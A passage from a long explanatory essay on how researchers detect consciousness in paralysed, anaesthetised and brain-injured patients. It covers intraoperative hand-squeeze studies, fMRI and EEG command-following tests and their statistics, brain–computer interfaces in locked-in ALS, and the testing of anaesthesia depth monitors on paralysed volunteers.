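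In a published debate, Pandit proposes a scale of responses, from none to a movement that the patient makes to alert the staff, with each level reflecting a different mental state. Russell and Wang reply that the responses do not divide so neatly and that the technique itself prevents patients from reaching the higher levels. They would treat any response as a sign of consciousness, because an anaesthetist who explains away a weak one may leave a patient awake.

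The pain signals are a problem for Pandit's proposal if it is meant to cover every patient, since five of Sanders and colleagues' twelve responders reported pain, as did about half of those in the later study. The others did not, so some patients may well have been in the neutral state he describes. The lack of spontaneous movement is weaker evidence of that state than it appears, because a heavily drugged person may be in distress and still lack the initiative to act, or may not realise that one hand works.

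*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites two studies with 300 patients who had no paralysing drug. None moved on command, even at similarly light levels of anaesthesia, although such patients often jerk or grimace. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain. When the brain sends a command to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with the sensations that come back. Under paralysis none come back, and the mismatch wakes the cortex. He thinks being able to move one hand reduces the mismatch a little, which would explain why forearm patients are alert enough to obey but not distressed.

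Pandit concedes that he fitted the theory to the observations afterwards and that it has not yet predicted anything new. He also concedes that patients in the forearm studies may be calm because staff told them beforehand what to expect. If the theory is right, patients without a free hand, who are the great majority, would be more awake and more distressed than the forearm studies suggest.

He draws on NAP5 for support, in which about 1 in 8,000 patients given a paralysing drug reported awareness, compared with 1 in 136,000 without one, a 17-fold difference. Domino's abstract gives rates from interviews of 0.18 per cent with a paralysing drug and 0.10 per cent without, which is less than a twofold difference. Most of the difference in NAP5 may therefore come from what patients report without being asked. Someone who was briefly aware but able to move may not have thought it worth reporting,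 whereas patients in NAP5 found being unable to move more distressing than anything else, including pain.

The third reading is that a squeeze involves no experience. People do some simple things automatically, and a brain under light anaesthesia might turn "squeeze my hand" into a movement without the person consciously hearing the words. Lennertz and colleagues tested part of this by also speaking nonsense to their patients. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If those 17 had moved at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that patients understood the command. The other 20 responders fell into neither group. A groggy person who expects to be told to squeeze might squeeze at the sound of any voice, so a response to nonsense does not rule out experience.

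A patient might also understand a command without experiencing it, and no test of this kind can completely rule that out. Automatic responding is least plausible when the patient has to do more than obey. Squeezing a second time to report pain requires patients to consult how they feel, and Tunstall's patient kept up an exchange. Automatic responding remains possible in someone who moved a finger once. The three readings may apply to different patients. Most likely, some were fully awake, some were in a dulled state, and a few made movements that meant nothing.

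### What silence afterwards is worth

If most of the responders had some experience, failure to remember is very weak evidence of unconsciousness. In the pooled groups, 88 per cent of conscious patients forget. If a doctor starts from an even chance that a patient was conscious, learning that the patient remembers nothing lowers that probability only to about 47 per cent.

None of the 253 patients in Sanders and colleagues' study remembered anything. At a recall rate of 1 or 2 in 1,000, fewer than one would be expected to. Twelve had answered a command and five had reported pain, but anyone who had only the interviews would have concluded that the anaesthetics had worked every time.

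Halder and colleagues sedated six paralysed volunteers with propofol. None of them remembered anything from that period, including the electrical pulses that the researchers used to test their nerves. The researchers did not count this as proof of unconsciousness, because propofol impairs memory.

Some researchers have looked for traces of memory that patients cannot deliberately retrieve. In a 1994 study, Schwender and colleagues played a summary of *Robinson Crusoe* to heart patients during surgery and later asked what came to mind at the word "Friday". Some mentioned desert islands, without knowing that they had heard the story. In a replication reported at the 2015 symposium, 25 sedated intensive care patients heard either *Robinson Crusoe* or *Cinderella*. Three answered "Robinson Crusoe", but two had heard *Cinderella*. Even a clear positive result would not show that patients had been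 conscious since, as Bonhomme and colleagues note, an unconscious brain may also lay down such traces.

A patient's failure to report any memories is weak evidence that they were unaware, but how weak depends on the drugs they received. A person with Guillain–Barré syndrome who received no sedatives, and whose mind was clear, would probably remember much of a week of paralysis, so remembering nothing would be a better reason to think there had been little to remember. Most patients on ventilators do receive sedatives, so doctors would need to know which drugs they had and when.

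### An operation under curare and a drug that erases memory

In his 1978 article *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined replacing general anaesthetic with curare and an amnesic drug that has no effect during the operation but later erases every memory of it. The curare keeps the patient still while the surgeon cuts. The patient wakes without complaint and cannot tell from memory that there was no anaesthetic. Dennett thought most people would intuitively reject this substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer.

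Two years earlier, when writing about dreams, he had suggested that people might remember experiences they never had. Here he describes the reverse, an experience that leaves no memory.

The case for saying that the patient suffers is strong. By stipulation, the amnesic has no effect until the operation is over. Before that, the patient is in the same state as someone given only curare, and the volunteers' reports leave no doubt that such a person is awake and can feel. Suppose the anaesthetist forgets to give the amnesic, and the patient later describes the agony. Anyone who denies that a patient given the amnesic also suffered must hold that a drug taking effect at three o'clock can determine whether someone was in pain at noon.

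Real anaesthetic drugs mostly prevent memories from forming instead of erasing them later, and they also dull the mind. A person whose memory lasts only a few seconds might not be able to dread the next cut or connect it with the last one. That could make the experience less terrible, but it would not make it painless. The women in King and colleagues' study are the closest cases in this literature to Dennett's patient, and 24 of the 30 signalled pain at the incision.

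If Dennett's patient suffers, we cannot tell that an anaesthetic has worked from the patient lying still during the operation and being content afterwards. A hospital that compared Dennett's mixture with a proper anaesthetic by watching patients and then interviewing them would find no difference. To tell the two apart, it would have to give patients a way to answer during the operation, or find a brain measurement that did not depend on memory or movement.

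People often argue that pain matters less if nobody remembers it. This argument assumes that the pain occurred, so it cannot show that the patient felt nothing. It has some merit, because a patient who forgets does not have nightmares or avoid hospitals for years, and the harm ends with the operation. Bonhomme and colleagues cite a survey that asked people which states of consciousness they would accept under anaesthesia, and both pain and later recall weighed heavily in their answers.

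There is a separate dispute about how much less suffering matters if it is forgotten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines being a patient who wakes in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Doctors make all such patients forget the pain. Parfit would much rather learn that he had already had the ten hours. People care less about forgotten pain once it is past, but he would still dread the hour to come, even though he knows he will forget that too. Messina and colleagues, in another of the symposium abstracts, take the firmer view that wakefulness with pain or distress during surgery is ethically unacceptable even if it has no psychological after-effects.

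## Answers given through brain signals

A cuff let some surgical patients answer with one hand, but a person whose brainstem or motor neurons no longer work has no muscle that a cuff could protect. Researchers have tried to give such people another way to answer by recording their brain activity. They ask the person to do a mental task that takes some effort to sustain, such as imagining a game of tennis or counting how often their own name comes up in a list. They count it as a response if the person's brain activity changes when they give the instruction, in the same way as in healthy people who follow it.

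Researchers use two main kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. It locates this activity fairly well, but the patient has to lie still in a scanner. Electroencephalography (EEG) is much less precise about location, but it can be recorded at the bedside.

### Imagining tennis

The British neuroscientist Adrian Owen began with tests that gave the patient no task to perform. The Maclean's article *The story behind a vegetative patient’s shocking recovery* describes how he showed family photographs to Kate Bainbridge, a young woman diagnosed as vegetative after a viral infection. Her brain responded as a healthy person's would. She later recovered, but Owen says the scan had shown only that the face-recognition areas of her brain still worked.

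He also played patients sentences such as "The dates and pears are in the bowl", in which some words have two possible meanings when heard. A 30-year-old man who had had a stroke showed the same extra brain activity as healthy people do when they work out the meaning. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?*, neurologists who heard about this asked Owen whether the man was conscious. A brain may process faces and words automatically, so Owen realised he needed a different experiment, with a task that a patient could choose to do or not do.

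In 2006 Owen, Steven Laureys and colleagues reported in *Science* on a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for unresponsive wakefulness syndrome after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. In healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and imagining the walk activates regions that process places and routes. Her brain showed the same pattern as theirs after each instruction. The researchers concluded that the results showed beyond doubt that she was conscious.

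The French neurologist Lionel Naccache was less sure, and in a comment quoted by The Psychologist he asked why a conscious woman with intact motor pathways made no deliberate movement. A possible answer came in 2015, when Davinia Fernández-Espejo, Owen and a colleague found damage to the fibres between the thalamus and the motor cortex in a patient who followed commands only in the scanner. Such damage could stop an intention from becoming a movement even if the route from the cortex to the muscles is intact. The finding comes from one patient, though, and does not show that the woman in the 2006 case had the same injury.

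Other critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen's group replied that her activity continued for the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest, and that healthy people who merely heard a sentence about tennis showed no sustained response. This makes an automatic reaction less likely, though a damaged brain might sustain such a reaction for longer than a healthy one.

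Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) reported in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* that they gave the same two tasks to 54 patients. Five of them, four diagnosed as vegetative, produced the expected patterns. The researchers then used the tasks as a code, with one kind of imagery meaning yes and the other meaning no. Sixteen healthy volunteers answered three questions each, and the researchers read all 48 answers correctly from the scans. They then asked one of the five patients six questions about his life, such as whether his father had a certain name. He answered five correctly. On the sixth, they found almost no activity in the relevant regions.

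Random guessing would get all five answers right about once in 32 tries, so five correct answers alone are modest evidence. The way the researchers asked for them matters more than the number. After each question they gave the same neutral cue, the word "answer", whichever reply was correct. Nobody said "tennis" at that point, so the word could not have set off the patient's brain activity, which depended on the facts about his family.

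A later patient, Mr R, answered more questions. Matthew Owen, Hight and Hudetz (2025) describe his case in *Neural Voices of Patients with Severe Brain Injury?* Doctors had regularly diagnosed him as vegetative in the 12 years since a brain injury in December 1999, but in the scanner he correctly answered questions about his name, the date and where he was. He also knew the name of his support worker, whom he had met only after the injury, so he must have formed at least one new memory while doctors thought he was unaware. Researchers asked him twice whether he was in pain, and both times he answered no.

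### A response before the first movement

None of these patients had shown consciousness in any other way, so nobody could check the result. A partial check is possible when a patient starts to move soon afterwards. *Detecting consciousness in a totally locked-in patient* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a 21-year-old woman whom Caroline Schnakers and colleagues in Liège tested after a stroke had left her in a state that looked like coma. They recorded her EEG while reading her a list of names that included her own. In some runs she only had to listen, and in others they asked her to pay special attention to one name. They looked for the P300, a change in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a sound that matters to the listener.

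On days 25 and 39 after the patient's stroke, the researchers found no sign that she was following the instruction to attend to her own name. On day 49, her P300 to her name was larger when they had asked her to attend to it than when they had not. A person's own name produces some P300 anyway, even in sleep, so the important result is the difference between the runs. Fourteen days after the day 49 test, she began to move a finger when asked.

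The movement makes it more likely that the result on day 49 was real, because a patient on her way to obeying commands might well obey one in her head first. Without it there would be more reason for doubt, since if each session had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, three sessions would produce at least one about 14 per cent of the time. The two earlier results are harder to interpret. On day 39 she may have been unconscious, or awake but too tired to keep her attention on a list of names, and her EEG does not distinguish between these.

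Researchers can also ask patients to try to make a movement they cannot make. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a man who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to try to move his left or right hand. Using only four scalp electrodes, they found changes in the rhythms over his motor cortex that followed the commands. Paralysed volunteers also went on trying to move, and trying comes more naturally than imagining tennis. However, such tests need careful statistics. In 2011 Cruse's group had reported that three of 16 vegetative patients followed commands on EEG, but Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and concluded that the evidence did not hold up.

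### The man who remembered the scanner

Juan Torres, a 19-year-old from near Toronto, choked on vomit in his sleep in July 2013, and his brain went without oxygen. Doctors diagnosed him as vegetative. About two months later his family took him to Owen's laboratory in London, Ontario, where researchers examined him several times in one week and found each time that he met the criteria for the vegetative state. Within weeks he blew a dog whistle that his father had put between his lips, and soon afterwards he began to mouth words, then whisper.

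In May 2014 he returned to the laboratory, where the researchers tested his memory of the first visit. They showed him photographs of people he had met there, mixed with some of similar-looking strangers, and did the same with objects. According to Maclean's, he picked out all five faces and three of the four objects. He named the research coordinator, and described another person's voice so well that the people in the room laughed.

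This is unusually good evidence. If each face had appeared beside one stranger, he would have guessed all five correctly only about once in 32 attempts, and he could not have guessed a name or a voice. The visit lasted only a few days, so most of the memories can be dated to it. His memory of the coordinator cannot, because he had met her once before, in August. The test assumes that he had not seen the same people again on the day of his return. If he had not, he was very probably aware of his surroundings for at least part of a week in which every bedside examination classed him as vegetative.

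The brain recordings had not revealed it either, though accounts of them differ. Maclean's reports that the fMRI was inconclusive because he moved too much. In *Border Line*, Owen describes what appears to be the same case, calling the patient Stephen, and writes that neither fMRI nor EEG gave a positive result. The difference matters because a spoiled recording is no evidence either way, while a clean recording without a response is weak evidence of unconsciousness. Stephen later remembered the electrodes and lying in the scanner, even though the recordings had not detected his awareness.

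Owen suggests that the damage had cut the motor cortex off from the thalamus and could have hidden activity that a scan would normally pick up. Nobody tested this explanation. Torres may instead have been too drowsy or confused to imagine anything for 30 seconds at a time. He recalls those months in fragments and compares them to being half-asleep and frozen.

*Memory During the Presumed Vegetative State* (2020) describes a patient who also reported rich memories of a period when he was completely unresponsive and met the criteria for the vegetative state. The best test of the method would be a patient who produced a clear positive scan in one of these studies, later recovered speech, and said, unprompted, that he remembered imagining tennis during the session. Owen told Maclean's that he had seen nobody else like Torres in almost 20 years and hundreds of patients.

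### How many patients the tests find

Most early studies were small, and each was done at a single hospital. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 353 adults tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. All had a bedside examination within a week of the brain recording. Examiners saw no response to commands in 241 patients, but 60 of these (25 per cent) followed a command on fMRI or EEG, a pattern called cognitive motor dissociation.

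Some summaries overstate this. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article, applies the figure of up to one in four to people diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. But that figure comes from all 241 patients, 101 of whom were in the minimally conscious state. Of the other 140, who were in a coma or had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 28 (one in five) passed.

The other 112 patients are just as important for interpreting a negative result. They had obeyed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, so they should have been able to follow an instruction, but the brain recordings detected this ability in only 43 of them (38 per cent).

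| Brain recordings used | Positive among patients who did not respond to commands | Positive among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

Imagining tennis on and off for several minutes requires more memory and persistence than squeezing a hand once. The centres had also set their thresholds high to avoid false alarms. Even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the study. Brain-injured patients also vary in alertness, so one who obeyed a command one day may have been half asleep in the scanner the next.

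In patients who had both fMRI and EEG, the two tests agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. This should worry anyone who relies on a positive scan, because two tests of the same steady ability ought to agree more often. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuated between the sessions or that the two methods measure somewhat different things. Some of the positives may also have been false, although this can hardly explain most of them. If none of the 241 patients could follow a command and 5 per cent of tests gave a false alarm, about 12 patients would have passed, but 60 did.

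The 25 per cent figure also does not describe unresponsive patients in general. The proportion at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. Many of the patients had survived for months or years and had families who brought them to a research hospital. Thirty-six per cent of those with a head injury passed, but only 9 per cent of those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually after cardiac arrest. Matthew Owen and colleagues cite a study led by Jiahui Pan in which 40 per cent of patients diagnosed as vegetative followed commands. Because there is no agreed procedure, it is hard to tell how much these differences come from the patients and how much from the tests. Specialists were still seeking agreement in 2025, when *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions.

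### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient can or cannot follow commands, and the patient then fails the test. Bodien and colleagues' figure for patients who responded at the bedside can stand in for the test's sensitivity, the proportion of able patients whom it detects. The false-positive rate is unknown, so assume 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule:

**P(able | negative) = (0.5 × 0.62) ÷ (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39**

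The failed test lowers the probability only from 50 to 39 per cent. A positive result would have raised it to 88 per cent.

| Probability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 46% |
| 50% | 39% | 88% |
| 90% | 85% | 99% |

The bottom row applies to someone like the 60-year-old man with Guillain–Barré syndrome, whose disease gave little reason to doubt that he was conscious. If he had failed the test of imagining tennis, his doctors should have given that result almost no weight. In the top row, a patient with a positive result is still slightly more likely than not to be unable to follow commands, because false positives among the many patients who can't slightly outnumber true positives among the few who can.

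Using both fMRI and EEG helps. With the 58 per cent sensitivity that Bodien and colleagues found for the pair, a negative result would lower a 50 per cent chance that a patient is conscious to about 31 per cent, if the two tests together still gave only 5 per cent false alarms. Repeating a test helps less than it may appear to, because although a patient who slept through the first session might pass the second, one who has lost the ability to understand speech will fail every time.

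That last patient shows why the calculation, if anything, overstates how well the test detects consciousness. The calculation concerns the ability to follow commands, and a person can be conscious without that ability. Someone with damaged language may feel pain and recognise a daughter's voice but not understand "imagine playing tennis". The test's sensitivity must therefore be lower for consciousness than for command-following, by an unknown amount, so a negative result is even weaker evidence that a patient is unconscious.

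The same numbers give a rough idea of how many patients the tests missed. If the tests detect 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands and wrongly pass 5 per cent of those who cannot, then about 60 per cent of the 241 would have to be able to follow commands for 25 per cent to test positive. This estimate is very uncertain, and it would fall to about 31 per cent if the tests had detected 70 per cent, as in the least successful group of healthy volunteers. The unresponsive patients may also have differed from those who responded at the bedside in ways that changed how often they passed.

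The false-positive rate is the least certain figure here, because measuring it would require a group of people who are certainly unconscious. People under anaesthesia are the closest substitute. In an experiment by Zirui Huang and colleagues, described by Matthew Owen and colleagues, 29 healthy volunteers received enough propofol to stop responding, and the researchers then asked them to imagine playing tennis or walking. One showed convincing signs of following the instructions. If that volunteer was unconscious, the false-positive rate was about 3 per cent. But the volunteer may have been awake, as some patients are during surgery, and a sedated healthy brain may produce fewer false positives than an injured one.

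### Whether the activity shows consciousness

The neurologist Parashkev Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker think most of this reasoning starts from a mistake. In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (2010), they argue that the 2006 study did not show that the woman had done anything in her mind. Healthy people show a certain pattern of brain activity when they imagine tennis, but that doesn't mean everyone who shows this pattern is imagining tennis.

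There are also reasons to think that the pattern of brain activity can occur without the mental act. The supplementary motor area is active when people imagine any movement, when they hold back from moving, and when they watch others move. It can also respond to things shown too briefly to be noticed. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe sometimes fail to see an object on one side when another appears on the opposite side, yet the unseen object still produces strong activity in the visual areas of the brain. If such patients could not speak, a researcher might wrongly conclude from the scan that they had seen it.

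A defender can answer that doctors routinely reason from effects to causes. They infer measles from a typical rash in an unvaccinated child because little else produces that rash. The inference from a scan likewise depends on how often a sustained pattern that switches on and off with the instructions occurs in someone who is not following them. Nachev and Hacker reply that nobody knows this for vegetative patients and nobody can find out, because there is no independent standard to check the scans against. They think findings from healthy brains do not help, because the difference between those brains and the patient's is what is in doubt.

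They are right that the false-positive rate is missing, but evidence from other people still has some value. The patients have injured human brains, and some people with similar injuries can follow commands both at the bedside and in the scanner. The woman in Liège moved from one group to the other within a fortnight. Cases like hers cannot provide an error rate, but they make it more plausible that the recordings pick up real attempts to obey.

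One objection from Nachev and Hacker involves an imaginary patient, the "asymptotic perseverator", who can only repeat the last activity someone requested until the next request arrives. In the 2006 experiment, such a patient would have produced the same scans as a conscious one, yet Nachev and Hacker would no more call the patient conscious than a keyboard with sticky keys. They also deny that the woman's response was voluntary, since nobody had shown that she could choose to do otherwise, and a refusal would have looked the same as an inability to respond.

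Both objections are strong against the 2006 study but much weaker against the later ones. When Monti's patient heard the word "answer", he had to choose between two activities himself, and the correct choice changed from question to question. A mechanism that only prolonged the effect of the last request would have provided no basis for choosing the correct answer to a question about his father's name.

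Nachev and Hacker accept that a totally paralysed person could, in principle, communicate through coded brain activity. But they insist that such answers justify attributing only the powers needed to give them. They point out that a simple computer program could answer six questions about a man's past, but no simple program could have written the book that Jean-Dominique Bauby, a locked-in French journalist, dictated by blinking. They would treat Bauby as fully capable even if he had dictated it through brain signals.

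Nachev and Hacker's comparison with a program proves less than they want, because someone would have to build the program and supply it with the facts. In people, picking out a spoken question, retrieving the answer and holding a code in mind for half a minute normally go with awareness. If these abilities are not enough to show consciousness, it is hard to see why the hand squeezes with which Michael Tunstall's patient conversed during surgery should be. But Nachev and Hacker are right that a few answers establish little beyond consciousness. Mr R's "no" is good evidence that he understood the question about pain, but it does not show that he could weigh up whether to continue treatment.

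They would also replace the verdict "conscious" or "unconscious" with a description of what the patient can do and how well. Doctors planning rehabilitation would find that more useful than a label. But a nurse could not use the description to decide whether a patient who can do almost nothing needs pain relief before a dressing change, because that depends on whether the patient feels anything.

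In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne defend the attempt to detect consciousness without relying on behaviour. They agree that the scans had not proved the patients conscious, but think the results are significant. They disagree with Nachev and Hacker about what could count as a standard for consciousness. Shea and Bayne propose treating consciousness as a natural kind, like gold or water, whose features tend to occur together because they share an underlying cause. Researchers would start from clear cases, look for capacities and brain responses that cluster in conscious people, and see how many of these a patient has.

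People could usually identify gold before they had a perfect test for it. Long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, they recognised it by its colour, weight, softness and resistance to acid. Each property could mislead on its own, but together they sorted most samples correctly. When chemists found what the good samples had in common, they could correct earlier mistakes. In the same way, a patient's P300, response to imagery and pattern of injury might together support a conclusion that none could support alone.

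The method depends on consciousness having such an underlying unity. If consciousness is instead a set of loosely related abilities, and injury can remove some while leaving others, the features of healthy people may not cluster in the same way in patients. There would then be a much stronger case for checking each ability separately, as Nachev and Hacker demand. The poor agreement between fMRI and EEG in Bodien and colleagues' patients is weak evidence against a cluster, because tests that miss most able patients would agree poorly even if the features did cluster.

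Matthew Owen and colleagues argue that brain activity counts as an answer only if the patient's conscious intention explains it. Some physicalists hold that the mind depends on the brain's physical states but is distinct from them, and that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If so, the intention seems to play no part in causing the brain activity. Owen and colleagues prefer a view derived from Aristotle, in which mental and bodily powers belong to one human being and an intention can explain neural activity.

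The problem is serious in the philosophy of mind, but it gives no special reason to distrust a scanner. If intentions never cause brain activity, they never cause speech either, because speech begins with brain activity. Yet we don't ignore a patient who says she is in pain. Someone who thinks intentions have no effects can still treat both speech and brain signals as evidence, as long as the same brain process produces the answer and the intention.

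### The completely locked-in state in ALS

Many people with advanced ALS have months or years to practise answering by brain signal before they lose their eye movements and come to depend on it, but early attempts failed. Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, reviewed 35 severely paralysed patients, 29 of them with ALS, whom researchers had trained to control a computer by brain activity. None of the seven who were completely locked in achieved even yes-or-no communication. Among the rest, more severe paralysis was not associated with worse control.

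Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thought might fade when it no longer has any effect. A person who wants a drink but cannot fetch or ask for one gets no reward for wanting it, and behaviour that is never rewarded tends to die out. They drew on experiments in which rats paralysed with curare had seemed unable to learn by reward.

If the hypothesis is right, a completely locked-in patient might still hear, feel and remember, but no longer form the intention to answer. Any test that requires the patient's effort would then fail to detect this consciousness. But seven patients is a small sample, and they began training only after losing all movement, so they had to learn an unfamiliar skill without being able to say what was going wrong. ALS may also have damaged the parts of the brain the training relied on.

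In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues seemed to overturn the earlier finding. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* reported that four patients answered yes-or-no questions by thinking the answer, with about 70 per cent accuracy. The researchers measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients were communicating. In 2019 the German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct by Chaudhary and Birbaumer, including incomplete records of the sessions, and the journal retracted the paper. Both men disputed the misconduct finding.

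Even if the data had been sound, 70 per cent accuracy would have been weak evidence. Someone guessing between two answers gets at least 14 of 20 right about 6 per cent of the time. Nachev and Hacker had pointed out that yes-or-no codes need long runs of questions, whereas a spelled word is very unlikely to arise by chance. A 26-letter alphabet allows about 140 trillion different ten-letter strings.

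*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient enabled via auditory neurofeedback training* (Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2022) describes a man in his thirties with ALS who learned to spell using brain signals. He had agreed to the operation through eye movements while he could still move his eyes. In 2019 surgeons placed two small arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex. For almost three months he tried to control the signals by attempting movements, without success. The researchers then turned the firing rate of his neurons into a tone and asked him to make it higher or lower. He learned to do so within days, and about three weeks later he was spelling. The computer read out groups of letters, then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each with the tone.

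In 5,700 practice trials he matched the target tone about 87 per cent of the time. He failed to produce the high tone, which meant yes, on about 20 per cent of the trials that required it, and produced it by mistake on about 6 per cent of the others. He spelled roughly one letter a minute, and produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days he tried. He asked for soup and curry, and for an album by the band Tool to be played loud. He invited his small son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him, and wrote "I love my cool son."

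This result comes from one patient, and the researchers' history is a reason to examine it carefully. Still, messages like these are far stronger evidence than yes-or-no answers. They contain requests that nobody had suggested to him, and unlike Rom Houben, he had no facilitator holding his hand. His messages on good days leave little doubt that he was conscious and had things he wanted to say. The bad days are harder to interpret, since he may have been tired, uninterested or unable to control the signal.

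His messages show that goal-directed thought can survive complete paralysis for months. He started soon after losing reliable eye movement and had help almost at once, so his messages do not refute the hypothesis for someone who has had no output for years. His control later declined, and by the time the paper appeared he was mostly limited to yes-or-no answers.

Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain–Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed a woman who had used an implant at home for seven years. She relied on it more as her control of an eye-tracking device failed. After six years she began to use the implant less, and eventually it became too unreliable to use. The researchers found no technical fault, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed her brain was shrinking.

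They think the disease itself probably ended her communication, though they allow for other explanations. If it did, it may also have caused some of the earlier failures, and fading motivation would not be needed to explain them. The shrinkage might eventually impair consciousness too, as other researchers concluded had happened in the two men with ALS whom doctors had thought completely locked in. But an electrode over the motor cortex depends on a small part of the brain, and a patient could lose control of that part long before losing the ability to hear what people say.

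## Brain measures that require no cooperation

A patient who cannot understand an instruction, or can no longer act on one, will fail every test that depends on following commands. Researchers have therefore looked for a number, calculated from brain activity, that is high in conscious people and low in unconscious ones, whether or not they can hear, understand or reply.

Researchers usually find such a number by comparing people who are plainly conscious with people who are presumably not, such as awake volunteers with volunteers who are deeply asleep or anaesthetised. But these groups differ in more than consciousness. Awake people blink, frown and tense their jaws, and scalp electrodes pick up electrical activity from those muscles as well as from the brain. Awake people also answer when someone speaks to them. A measure could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting muscle activity,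 or some part of the brain's preparation for responding, and would then be useless for a paralysed patient.

Researchers can check whether a measure mistakes muscle activity for brain activity by testing it on awake volunteers given a neuromuscular blocker, which stops muscle activity but leaves the person conscious. If the measure drops when the drug takes effect, it was at least partly measuring muscle.

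### Anaesthesia monitors

Many anaesthetists use monitors that turn the EEG from the forehead into a number between 0 and 100. The best known is the bispectral index (BIS), and anaesthetists aim for a reading below 60 during general anaesthesia.

In 2003 Messner and colleagues used succinylcholine to paralyse three awake members of their own team. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the volunteers' BIS fell from 96 or 97 to minimum values between 9 and 64. The monitor was an early version. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* adds that the researchers kept no record of the raw EEG, so nobody could check whether the volunteers' brain activity had also changed.

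Schuller and colleagues ran a better test in 2015, because the ten volunteers they paralysed could still answer with one hand and the researchers recorded a full EEG. The volunteers' BIS fell to a median of 66 after succinylcholine and 73 after rocuronium. Those medians suggest sedation more than anaesthesia, but an anaesthetist who saw a reading of 66 would be unlikely to conclude that the patient was wide awake.

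Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery then played the recordings into other monitors. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023), the monitor's main index dropped below 60 in eight of nine trials with rocuronium and nine of ten with succinylcholine. They played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not always produce the same numbers from the same EEG. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025), which tested a third device, the index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42 per cent of readings during paralysis were in the range that supposedly indicates anaesthesia.

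Replaying a recording through a new monitor adds no new people to the evidence, and the number of trials suggests that all three devices were tested on the same ten people. The studies are therefore good evidence that the monitors can fail, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail in other patients.

*Part 2* also gives reasons to doubt that the failure matters much during surgery. At least six clinical trials found less awareness among patients monitored with BIS, and those trials did not exclude paralysing drugs. In another study, paralysis barely changed the BIS of patients whose readings were already between 40 and 50. The secret BIS formula, which a researcher reconstructed in 2023, did not appear to use muscle activity deliberately. Halder and colleagues, however, say that such monitors explicitly include it.

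Muscle and brain signals overlap in frequency, so muscle activity can affect a reading whether or not the designers intended it to. The study of patients with readings between 40 and 50 is compatible with the volunteer studies. Deeply anaesthetised people probably have little muscle activity to lose, so a paralysing drug would hardly change their readings, but it can remove much of the signal that distinguishes an awake person. The clinical trials are the best argument for the monitors, although two of them compared BIS with another safeguard rather than with ordinary care. If the trials counted only awareness that patients later remembered, they also missed most of the patients who would have squeezed a hand if asked. A high reading in a paralysed patient is a good reason to give more anaesthetic, but a low reading is weak evidence that the patient is unconscious.

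### Six volunteers in three states

Commercial monitors are easy to criticise because their makers designed them to guide drug doses. Halder and colleagues tested measures that researchers had proposed on more scientific grounds. They analysed EEGs recorded at Flinders University between 2006 and 2008, when ten people had volunteered to be paralysed. Four could not tolerate an airway device in the throat while awake, which left five men and one woman, aged 40 to 73.

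The researchers used two minutes of EEG from each volunteer in each of three states. In the first, they were awake and could move. In the second, they were awake but paralysed with cisatracurium, and a cuff let them signal with one hand for up to 18 minutes. In the third, they were still paralysed and had received propofol. A good measure should stay the same between the first two states, where only muscle activity changes, and differ between the second and third, where muscle activity is absent throughout.

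One of the measures was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which estimates how far a signal can be compressed. A smooth, repeating wave compresses well and scores low, whereas an irregular signal scores high. Schartner, Seth and colleagues had found that the complexity of the EEG falls during propofol anaesthesia (*Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, 2015). Another was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the signal's power falls as frequency rises. Halder and colleagues also measured power in the standard EEG frequency bands, including alpha (8 to 13 cycles a second) and gamma (26 to 45).

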